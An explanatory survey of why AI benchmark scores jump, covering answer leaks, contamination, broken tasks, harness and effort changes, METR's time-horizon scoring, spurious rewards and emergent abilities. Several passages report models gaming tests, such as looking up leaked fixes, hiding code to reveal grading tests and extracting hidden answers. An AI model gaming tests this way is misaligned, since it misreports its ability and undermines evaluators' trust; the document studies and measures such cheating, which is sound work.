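If the model had needed retrieval for all 401 tasks where it retrieved a solution, its sealed score should have been near 32%, but it was 73%, or 534 tasks. Suppose the model again solved the 236 tasks it had solved without retrieval and again failed the 94 it had failed. Then it could solve 298 of the 401 tasks, about three quarters, on its own. Even if it had solved all 94 former failures, that number would be 204, or about half.

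A model may copy a leaked answer that it could have worked out itself, just as a student with the answer key may copy because it is quicker. Counting copied answers shows how often the model used the leak, but measuring how much its score depended on the leak requires retesting it without access. Opus 4.8's score fell by a net 14.1 points from 87.1 when open access was removed, so about 16% of its successes depended on that access, although 63% used a retrieved solution.

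The sealed score may be too low as a measure of programming ability, because the seal also blocked documentation that an honest programmer would consult. It may instead be too high, because Cursor still allowed access to package registries, which Poolside's model had searched for solutions, and because sealing doesn't remove what a model remembers from training. Jain adds that the size of the gap depends on the instructions. The model tried to look up answers more often when Cursor told it to keep working without stopping.

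Cursor also tested several generations of models on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark. These are the scores at each model's highest effort setting in the audit:

| Model | Open | Sealed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |

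Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the open score rose by 14.8 points and the sealed score by 6.0. So about 9 of the 15 points depended on open access. The other 6 need an explanation besides the leak, since run-to-run luck usually produces smaller changes on a benchmark of this kind.

The result for Opus 4.6 has some independent support. With the known leaks closed, CAIS measured 56.7% for that model on SWE-Bench Pro, slightly above the 53.4% that Anthropic had reported. CAIS and Anthropic used different harnesses, but there is no sign that Anthropic's figure relied on leaked answers.

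The older model had access to the same leaks, so the newer ones must have become more inclined, or more able, to use them. Jain describes one task in which the model tried to reproduce an old bug using the installed copy of the program. That copy already included the fix, so the bug did not appear. The model inferred that someone had already fixed the bug and searched for the fix.

### A leak that raised the score gradually

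At Poolside and Cursor, the answers were in or near the test environment. Answers can also leak through the training data, which is what "contamination" usually means. A German consortium found this kind of leak in its own model, Soofi S, after publishing a detailed list of the model's training data.

In a revised version of *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) report that the model's training data included paraphrased questions from GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. The team had deliberately added paraphrases of the training questions from 25 standard benchmarks, as other developers do. Benchmarks are usually divided into parts with names such as "train", "validation" and "test", and the team's software selected parts by name. GPQA is meant only for testing, but its single published part was not named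 "test", so the software included it. Three more benchmarks were included for the same reason, though the team did not use them to evaluate the model.

The paraphrases were part of a collection drawn from the 25 benchmarks, which in total made up about 0.05% of the data for the second phase of training. During that phase, the score on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the benchmark, rose from 32.3% to 43.4%. The rise was gradual, with no jump when the contaminated data was introduced, and was similar in size to the gains on other tests. The team's routine monitoring did not reveal the problem, and people outside the team found it by inspecting the public data.

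Comparing checkpoints would therefore have shown no jump, but Soofi S did score 9.6 points higher than Nemotron 3 Nano, a model with the same architecture. The team had first credited its gains in reasoning and science mainly to the reasoning material in the second phase, and that material may still have contributed. To separate its effect from that of the paraphrases, the team would have to repeat the training without the paraphrases. It instead removed GPQA from all the results.

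The team now checks each dataset against a list of approved parts and searches the final training data for word sequences that also appear in its tests. The approved list should prevent the same mistake, but the word search would probably not have caught it, because a paraphrase changes the words. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) tested standard filters on training items that posed the same problem as a test question in different words. A search for 13 matching words in a row removed 6.1% of the items found for one coding benchmark and 0.1% for another. All the filters together removed 10.9% and 0.6%.

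### Flaws that lower scores and flaws that raise them

Leaked answers can only raise a benchmark score, but other faults in a benchmark can lower it. OpenAI found both kinds of problem in two audits of coding benchmarks.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one set of tests called a function by a name that the task description never mentioned, so solutions that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

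OpenAI had picked these tasks because a strong model failed them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It represents about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%, and progress had slowed to 6 points in six months, which may partly reflect this ceiling.

The same audit found contamination, which raises scores instead of lowering them. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option that the description did not clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the option from a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task for up to 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the original solution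 or exact details of the task description for some tasks. This proves that the models had seen some of the material, but it doesn't show how many points that added to their scores.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. Its automated review found 200 broken tasks out of 731, and its engineers found 249. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. In one task, the description asked for a single space at the start of a line while the hidden tests required two, so a model that followed the instructions exactly would fail.

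| Flaw | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details missing from the description | Lowers it, except for a model that knows the original solution |
| Description contradicts the tests | Lowers it, with the same exception |
| Tests check too little | Raises it, because incomplete solutions pass |
| Original solution has leaked | Raises it, most of all where the tests are too strict |

Leaked answers help a model more on a badly made benchmark with overly strict tests than on a sound one. The tests came from the original solution, so a model that copies or remembers that solution passes them, while a model that solves the problem in its own way may not.

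Flawed tests alone can't explain a rise in scores, because they stay the same from one release to the next. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months on the same tasks. The engineers judged 482 tasks sound, and a score of 80.3% means 587 passes, so at least 105 passes were on broken tasks. For about 69 of the broken tasks, the flaw the engineers cited most often was that the tests checked too little, which makes them easy to pass. That leaves at least 36 passes on tasks whose main flaw should make an honest solution likely to fail. Models may have passed these by guessing the missing details from the surrounding code or by already knowing the answer.

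Outsiders can't take this calculation much further. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, objects that OpenAI published its findings without saying which tasks were broken, so nobody else can recalculate a model's score on the valid tasks. He wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results, its checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

### How to test for a leak, and what each test misses

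The most direct test for leaked answers is to change the questions, because a model that has memorised the answers should then score lower. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compares scores on 89 coding tasks with scores on versions whose requirements or starting code were slightly altered. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The alterations may also have made the tasks harder, so memorisation may not explain all of the drop. Testing a model known never to have seen the original tasks would help to separate the two effects.

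New questions in the same style as a benchmark's can also fail to expose contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues trained the open model Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Its accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half, and by about as much on the half it had not seen. When only 4 in 10,000 training items were rewritten questions, the rate the researchers estimated for real training data, the score on unseen questions still rose by 10 to 11 points. A different benchmark for the same ability is a better check. Olmo 3 showed no gain on a related set of detective puzzles, but it scored close to random guessing on them, so they may have been too hard to show an improvement. Whether such training counts as a leak or as practice on similar tasks depends partly on how a leak is defined.

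Sealed environments show how much a score depends on answers the model can find during the test. They don't detect memorised answers, and if they also block ordinary tools, part of the drop in score comes from losing those tools.

Transcript review can show how a model got its answer, but there are usually too many transcripts for people to read. The US standards agency NIST had language models review them, giving the reviewers a list of known forms of cheating, examples of each, and a general category for anything else. It found that models solved the task by cheating in at least 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a set of computer-security challenges, and at least 0.1% of those from SWE-bench Verified. On Cybench, NIST identified three such cases for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for nine other models. These rates are far below Cursor's 63%, which came from a newer model on a different benchmark,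 so a low rate in one setup is little evidence of a low rate in another.

A reviewer can see a model searching for an answer, but a model that remembers one may leave no trace. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports some apparent traces. Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared to state hidden marking rules that its instructions had never mentioned on 9 of 63 command-line tasks, compared with one for its predecessor. Even when a transcript shows that the model knew a rule, it doesn't show that the model would have failed without it.

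Another approach is to set tasks that no honest solution can pass. NIST describes work by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, who built impossible versions of common benchmarks and found that some leading models cheated in most cases. A pass on such a task is strong evidence of a shortcut. These tasks show how readily a model cheats, but not how many points cheating adds on the ordinary version.

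Searching the training data can settle whether it contained the test questions, as it did for GPQA, but few developers publish their data. Without it, researchers have to look for signs of memorisation in the model, which further training can weaken. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested detectors on a small Llama model that had trained on test questions and then received additional reinforcement learning. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, one detector fell from 57.5 after 64 steps of reinforcement learning to 52.9 after 156, while another stayed at about 54 or 55 throughout. Neither was much better than guessing even at the start, so a negative result from such a detector is very weak evidence that a model did not train on the test questions.

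Recitation, when it occurs, is much stronger evidence. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes what base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants, wrote after they had answered a question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued with the next questions in the test, in order, including their solutions and a spelling mistake from the original. Over many runs, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

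The same work proposes a corrected score that marks every recited question wrong. This lowers the ERNIE model's average over 20 benchmark entries from 85.2 to 68.6, and its HumanEval score from 100 to 3.7. The correction assumes, as cutting Opus 4.8 to 32% did, that the model could not have solved any of those questions by itself, so 3.7 is best read as a pessimistic limit. The correction can also be too lenient, because it counts only exact recitations. HumanEval+ uses the same problems as HumanEval with more tests, yet only 6% of it counts as leaked for the ERNIE model, probably because the model recited the HumanEval reference solutions, which differ from those in HumanEval+.

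## Changes in test conditions and in preparation for the test

A score can also jump because the testers changed the conditions, even if no answers leaked. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, less than two months after its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize foundation. The games come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with how many people needed, not just on how many games it solves. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored only about 48% on the public ones.

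According to a footnote to OpenAI's table, Astra played with OpenAI's own harness. Sol's 7.8% came from ARC Prize's standard harness, so both the model and the harness changed between the two scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out and admits that TNW's launch coverage left it out.

### Splitting the 92 points

ARC Prize tested Astra on both harnesses, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes. These are the best scores on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize uses for its official results:

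| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | no score |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The headline gap is 99.9 − 7.8 = 92.1 points. Switching from Sol to Astra on the standard harness accounts for 54.9 of them (62.7 − 7.8), and moving Astra to the other harness accounts for the remaining 37.2. By this count, the new model produced about 60% of the gap and the harness about 40%.

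However, the split between harness and model depends on Sol's missing score, x. If the harness changes first and the model second, the harness accounts for x − 7.8 points and the model for 99.9 − x. Changing the model first gives the same split only if x is 45.0, which would mean that the adapter helps both models equally. If x has any other value, the harness and the model interact, and the 37.2 points measure the adapter's effect on Astra, not its general effect.

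In July, OpenAI had run a test close to the missing one. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol scores 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's. If OpenAI's harness also added 25 points on the semi-private games, x would be about 33, leaving 67 points for the model. If it instead multiplied the score by the same factor as on the public games, x would be about 22, leaving 77. Either way, changing the harness first attributes more points to the new model than the 54.9 above.

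Both estimates are rough because they apply a result from one set of games to another, and OpenAI's July harness may differ in detail from the adapter that ARC Prize used. Astra also scored so close to the top of the scale that the adapter could have added at most another tenth of a point. Filling the cell would require running Sol with the adapter on the semi-private games.

### How a harness can add 37 points

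OpenAI's engineers looked at Sol's attempts because the low score puzzled them. They found the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see a record of its moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, so Sol lost track of its early moves.

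OpenAI made two changes. Its harness keeps the reasoning from one turn to the next, and when the history gets too long it uses compaction, which replaces old material with a summary. With these changes, Sol spent less time thinking before each action, followed more coherent strategies, and produced about a sixth as much text.

OpenAI reports only the combined effect of these two changes on the score. Learning whether the memory of past reasoning caused most of that effect would require two more runs, each with only one of the changes.

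Extra computing doesn't fit as an explanation for Astra's higher score, because the 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run cost about $26,000. ARC Prize also found that the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast on the cases that both harnesses solved.

Developers also let users choose how much reasoning a model does, a setting called effort. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels:

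| Effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The 37.2-point difference is between Astra's best results on the two harnesses, one at maximum effort and the other at high effort. At equal effort, the difference ranges from 36 to 80 points. Someone who had tested only at low effort would have concluded that the result depended almost entirely on the harness.

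Effort changes the score by 45 points on the standard harness and 3 on the adapter. One plausible reason is that a model that has to work out the game again every turn needs a lot of reasoning each time, while one that keeps its conclusions doesn't. The top row is harder to explain, because if "none" really switches off private reasoning, the adapter has little reasoning to preserve, yet it still adds 61.5 points. Most of that gain would then have to come from compaction or some other difference between the harnesses. Astra also did worse with low effort than with none, which is odd.

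### Which score is the right one

ARC Prize now reports both results because it thinks they measure different things. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, so it suits comparisons between models. The adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. The 7.8% and 62.7% scores are the ones to compare when explaining the jump from Sol to Astra, because both used the same harness.

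But the same harness may not suit every model equally well. OpenAI says it both trains and deploys its models with their earlier reasoning kept in context. A harness that discards this reasoning therefore tests them under conditions they weren't trained for, and may lower their scores more than it lowers a competitor's. OpenAI has an obvious interest in making this argument, but François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted much of it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he objects to harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but not to general settings available to every customer. He conceded that allowing such settings creates "a potential parity issue" between companies, which he finds acceptable if they report the settings and the cost.

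Harnesses with tools can raise scores further. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives that model an official score of 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, by the makers of the open-source agent toolkit Strands Agents, reports that the same model completed every level with a harness that let it keep a searchable log of the game and write programs. The model wrote 734 scripts over 25 games. TNW reports that Nvidia also built a harness with which Opus 5 cleared every level.

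Strands Agents has a product to promote, and its 25 games are apparently the public ones, so anyone can tune a harness on them. The official score comes from the semi-private games and from high effort only. The 70-point difference therefore doesn't measure the effect of the harness alone. It does suggest that a model released in July could get nearly everything right with enough help. If so, a score near 100% doesn't by itself show that Astra can do something older models can't. The 62.7% is stronger evidence that Astra is a better model.

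A list of scores can hide a change of harness. ARC Prize's *Results* gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model, with 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6, and doesn't state the harness beside either score. By late November 2026, it also listed several later models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic above 96%. A researcher who plotted these scores by date would find a sudden rise in September, part of which comes from the change of harness.

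### Smaller changes in the same results table

ARC-AGI-3 is an extreme case. Epoch AI measured smaller harness effects on SWE-bench Verified, of 11 and 15 points, but these are still larger than the gains many new models make over their predecessors.

Prompts can differ too. On FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, OpenAI gave Astra an additional instruction to follow the project's conventions, reuse existing code and avoid unnecessary test files. Astra scored 64.5% on the extended version and 53.3% on the main one, against 60.6% and 47.5% for Sol. OpenAI says it did not optimise the instruction for the benchmark, and that the instruction resembles one in its coding product. The table lists no such instruction for Sol, so some of Astra's lead of 4 to 6 points may come from the prompt. Running Sol with the same instruction would show how much.

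According to another note, every score in the table is the highest at any effort level. Picking the best of several runs raises a score a little even if effort makes no difference. Astra's six adapter results, for instance, average 98.3%, which is 1.6 points below the headline figure. A difference that small is negligible next to a gap of 92 points, but not next to the point or two that separates many competing models.

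The choice of effort level can also change the older model's score, and so the size of the jump. OpenAI tested both models on attacks against software flaws from the previous three months, and first published scores of 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for Sol. TNW, citing an investigation by Fortune, reports that Sol's score later became 11.5%, measured at an effort level that OpenAI doesn't sell. The new figure reduced the ratio of Astra's score to Sol's from about seven to a little over three, although neither model had changed.

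Fortune found five altered figures, and not all of the changes favoured Astra. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, use the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning a test under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch because the model version, harness and grading are still changing. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which explanation applies unless the company says what it changed, and Chen proposes making such disclosure the norm.

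### One model, three time horizons

A change in scoring can matter even more than a change of harness. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes 50% of the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on these tasks more often than any public model that METR had tested with its standard agent harness. In some submissions it hid code that revealed the tests METR would use to mark the work. On another task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) therefore calculated the horizon in three ways:

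| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, and all three come from the same attempts by the same model. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. Depending on how METR scores the cheating, Sol is either somewhat behind that model or far ahead of it.

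METR's usual rule is to count cheating as failure. This probably underestimates Sol's horizon, because Sol, like Claude Opus 4.8 in Cursor's retests, could probably have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success gives Sol credit for work it didn't do. Leaving out the attempts in which Sol cheated removed all of the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a horizon of this size. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more.

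METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based on Sol's other benchmark results and the long-term trend. Some of those results came from OpenAI, which had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

METR believes that the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of a task influence how often a model cheats. If so, rewording an instruction could change the horizon both by changing what the model does and by changing how many of its attempts fall under the disputed rule.

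### Practice for the task

Developers can also raise a model's score without changing the test conditions, by preparing the model for the test, for example by training it on many problems of the same kind and in the same format. These problems needn't include any of the test questions, so this isn't a leak. It isn't necessarily wrong either, since training on realistic coding tasks may make the model better at programming. But if two models have the same general ability, the one that was prepared more for a benchmark will score higher on it.

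ARC-AGI-3 shows how closely test conditions and preparation are connected. OpenAI's harness helped partly because it recreated the conditions of the models' training. OpenAI says that the harness settings "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3", but that statement doesn't cover how much the training prepared Astra for games of this kind.

Astra's improvement over Sol was uneven. It scored 54.9 points higher on ARC-AGI-3 with the same harness, but only 0.3 points higher on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score (61.2 against 60.9 in OpenAI's table). OpenAI says that Astra received "targeted training for professional environments". On AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work, Astra scored 41.4%, compared with Sol's 18.1%. In Artificial Analysis's own tests, Astra scored about 80 points higher than Sol on a rating scale for long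 professional tasks, but about 80 points lower on another measure of such tasks, weighted by economic value. A general improvement in professional work should have raised both. Practice would explain the pattern if it was more similar to some of these tasks than to others, but so would a real ability that only some of them require.

A new test can show whether a lead depends on familiar material. OpenAI built its set of recent software flaws because it was concerned that the models had already seen the older ones. On the original benchmark, ExploitBench, Astra scored 100% and Sol 78.5%. Both did far worse on the recent flaws, but Astra's lead grew from 21.5 points to 33.5, or to 27.5 with Sol's revised score. The lead therefore doesn't seem to come from familiarity with the old flaws. That familiarity may still have raised both models' original scores, though the scores may instead have dropped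 because the new tasks were harder. A new test of the same type also doesn't remove the benefit of having practised that type of task.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt take a more direct approach in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They give every model the same practice for the task before comparing them again. In a hypothetical example, an older model scores 50% and a newer one 62%. After identical practice, they score 63% and 65%. The newer model's lead shrinks from 12 points to 2, so about 10 points of the original lead reflected a difference in preparation. If they had instead scored 63% and 75% after practice, preparation would not have explained any of the lead.

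This works because a model that has already practised a lot gains less from more practice. The method can fail near the top of the scale, where both models run out of room to improve and the lead would shrink anyway. The testers must also be able to train the models, which most outsiders can't do if a company doesn't release its model.

As their title indicates, the problem extends to emergent abilities. A small model may fail a multiple-choice test because it hasn't learned to answer with a letter, even if it knows some of the answers. If larger models learn the format from ordinary training, their scores will appear to jump at a certain size. Giving all the models equal practice with the format would then raise the small models' scores too, and the jump would occur at a smaller size or become less sharp.

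### When wrong rewards raise the score

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reported that the mathematics scores of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models rose even when training rewarded answers at random or rewarded wrong answers. A random reward contains no information about which answers are good, so the models can't have learned any mathematics from it. The rise must come from something the models already had or something about the test.

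The dispute that followed is mainly about four explanations, which predict different things:

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| The models had memorised the test questions | The gain disappears on newly written questions |
| They already tended to reason by writing code, and training made them do it more | A prompt that asks for code produces a similar gain without training |
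| The starting score was too low because of a poor prompt or format | The gain shrinks when the starting model gets its best conditions |
| The training algorithm is biased towards what a model already does | The gain under random rewards disappears when the bias is removed |

The explanation based on a low starting score is most closely related to changes in test conditions, because an unsuitable prompt format can lower a score. Almost any training might teach a model to put its answer where the grading program reads it, which would raise the score without changing the model's mathematical ability.

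The bias in the algorithm could strengthen whatever the model does most often, even when rewards are random. Random rewards encourage a given habit about as often as they discourage it, so their effects should cancel out, but they don't if the algorithm limits them in one direction more than in the other. Strengthening the model's most common approach would raise the score only if that approach was also a good one.

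So the bias can't explain the gains without something useful to strengthen, such as remembered answers or the habit of writing code. The models had both the memory and the habit before training, so something also had to make them rely on these more. Poolside's weekend jump likewise seems to have required both the leak and the training. A low starting score could be enough on its own if the testers gave the trained model better conditions than the original one. If the conditions were the same, training must have changed the model, if only by teaching it the format.

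The effects of random and wrong rewards may have different explanations. A wrong reward is consistent, so even with an unbiased algorithm it can favour a format or style of working that happens to accompany the wrong answer.

Developers who report that reinforcement learning with correct rewards raised a model's score should also train the same model with random rewards and compare the gains. For example, if correct rewards raised a Qwen2.5 score by 20 points and random rewards raised it by 15 (both numbers are invented), only the remaining 5 points could be credited to the information in the correct rewards.

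## Scoring rules that turn gradual improvement into a jump

A scoring rule can make scores jump even if testers apply it to every model under the same conditions. Researchers worked out how this happens during a dispute about emergent abilities.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". The idea goes back to *More Is Different*, a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. On tests of such an ability, small models score no better than guessing, and beyond a certain size the score rises well above that. Because the small models all score about the same, extrapolating from them doesn't predict the rise.

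"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" includes arithmetic with two- or three-digit numbers as an example. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until it had 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA until it had 68 billion. Another example is Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word means the same thing in two sentences. The largest versions of GPT-3 and of DeepMind's Chinchilla did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause, and suggested a different design. Google's PaLM later succeeded without that redesign, using 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's training compute, which showed that more scale could fix the failure.

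Factors other than size also matter. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than guessing on 14 tasks where LaMDA and GPT-3, both more than twice as large, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and a different way of splitting up numbers may have helped. Testing each difference between these models separately would cost too much, so nobody has done it.

### How an all-or-nothing rule produces a jump

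Suppose an answer needs k correct steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent. If the scoring rule gives credit only when every step is right, the expected score is

p × p × … × p = pᵏ.

On a ten-step task, a per-step accuracy p of 0.80 gives a score of 11%, 0.90 gives 35%, and 0.95 gives 60%. At 0.95 the model makes a quarter as many mistakes per step as at 0.80, but its score is more than five times as high.

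In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used this arithmetic to argue that many emergent abilities come from the scoring rule. They start from a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. A model that gives the correct token probability p has a loss of −log p, so p = exp(−loss). In many experiments, the loss falls smoothly as models grow, roughly as a power of their size N. If the loss is (N/c)^α, with c a constant and α negative, the all-or-nothing score for an answer of k tokens is

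exp(−k(N/c)^α).

The table shows an invented case with answers of ten tokens, where the loss halves each time the model becomes ten times larger.

| Parameters | Each token right | Whole answer right | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 50% | 0.1% | 5.0 |
| 1 billion | 71% | 3% | 2.9 |
| 10 billion | 84% | 18% | 1.6 |
| 100 billion | 92% | 42% | 0.8 |
| 1 trillion | 96% | 65% | 0.4 |

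The model improves gradually throughout the table. The number of wrong tokens falls fastest at the start, when the share of correct answers hardly changes. That share rises most between 10 and 100 billion parameters.

Short tests and a lack of large models can make the rise look even sharper. On a short test, a model with a very low success rate can score zero. The smallest model in the table would get none of 500 questions right about 61% of the time, so it would usually seem unable to do the task. When Schaeffer and colleagues did their tests, OpenAI offered four sizes of GPT-3, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next. Any rise between those two sizes looks like a single step on a graph, however gradual it would look with more models in between.

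The formula is only approximate, as the paper acknowledges, because mistakes are not independent. Suppose a model gets every step right on half the questions and 80% of steps right on the other half. It averages 90% of steps right, so the formula gives an all-or-nothing score of 35% over ten steps, but its actual score is 55%. When mistakes cluster in the harder questions, the scoring rule distorts the results less than the formula implies.

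### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues first had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. They scored each answer both for exact correctness and by token edit distance, which counts the tokens one must add, delete or replace to correct it. For answers of four or five digits, exact correctness jumped in the largest models, while edit distance improved smoothly. When they added more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. The share of exactly correct answers fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as pᵏ predicts.

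They then surveyed BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that hundreds of researchers put together. Possible jumps appeared under at most 5 of its 39 preferred scoring rules. More than 92% of the emergent abilities in a list that Jason Wei compiled by hand appeared under just two rules. One gives credit only when the output exactly matches the expected text, and the other only when the model gives its highest probability to the correct option.

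The 92% is weaker evidence than it looks, because if most BIG-bench results used those two rules, most jumps would appear under them even if the rules didn't cause the jumps. But BIG-bench often scores one task in several ways, and the paper reports that the jumps are missing under the other rules. In a direct test on tasks where LaMDA's scores had jumped under the multiple-choice rule, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer.

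Selection is also a problem. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about 10 model families, people could search some 88,000 combinations for jumps, and some would show one by chance. The paper's figure is about a million combinations, which seems to be a slip.

Finally, the researchers produced jumps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported emergent abilities. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. Other networks learned to classify handwritten characters. Their accuracy also rose smoothly with size, but it seemed to jump when the researchers gave credit only for classifying several images in a row correctly.

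The image experiments show that a scoring rule can make smooth progress look sudden. The rescored GPT-3 answers are better evidence that this happened in a case people had called emergent. Schaeffer and colleagues won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine-learning conference.

### The scoring rule as a single cause

Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". This explanation gives the jump a single cause, but it assumes that the underlying ability improved gradually, and that improvement may have had many causes. The same scoring rule was applied to small and large models, so it can't by itself explain why the large ones scored higher. The large models must also have been better, perhaps because of a combination of size, more data and longer training.

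As with the leak and the training at Poolside, the jump depended on both the scoring rule and the improvement. The rule helps explain why the score rose so suddenly but does little to explain why it rose at all.

The paper claims less than its title suggests. It says that language models may well have emergent abilities, and that only some of the claimed ones appear to be mirages. It lists the short tests and the scarcity of large models as causes, along with the scoring rule.

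Wei and colleagues had considered the scoring rule a year earlier. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that the loss was already improving among small models whose scores were flat. But they thought the lack of partial credit was "at best an incomplete explanation", since jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the model gives one short answer and there are no per-step success rates to multiply. A rule that counts only the top option can still hide gradual progress on such tasks, so it is better to test whether the jump remains under a continuous score.

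### Jumps that survive a change of scoring rule

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their loss on the training text instead of by size. They trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whether they had reached it through size or longer training.

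On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the beginning. On the other four (two collections of exam questions and two sets of math word problems), scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then started to rise. At that loss, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 11%. None of the 28 smaller models that the team trained separately scored clearly above guessing on these four benchmarks, so their scores showed no sign of the later rise.

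Du and colleagues then rescored the two exam benchmarks with continuous measures. The probability that models gave to the correct option stayed flat until the same threshold. The Brier score did improve earlier, but they argue that this improvement was not real progress. Consider a model that ignores the question and always puts all its probability on option A. If each of the four options is correct equally often, its average Brier score is

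¼ × 0 + ¾ × 2 = 1.5,

where lower is better. A model that ignores the question and gives every option 25% scores 0.75. The second model has halved its Brier score by becoming less confident, and still knows nothing about the subject.

They make the same objection to the LaMDA result. If Schaeffer and colleagues divided the Brier score by the number of options, only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing on the four tasks shown. Smooth improvement among scores worse than guessing may therefore tell us little about when the ability will appear.

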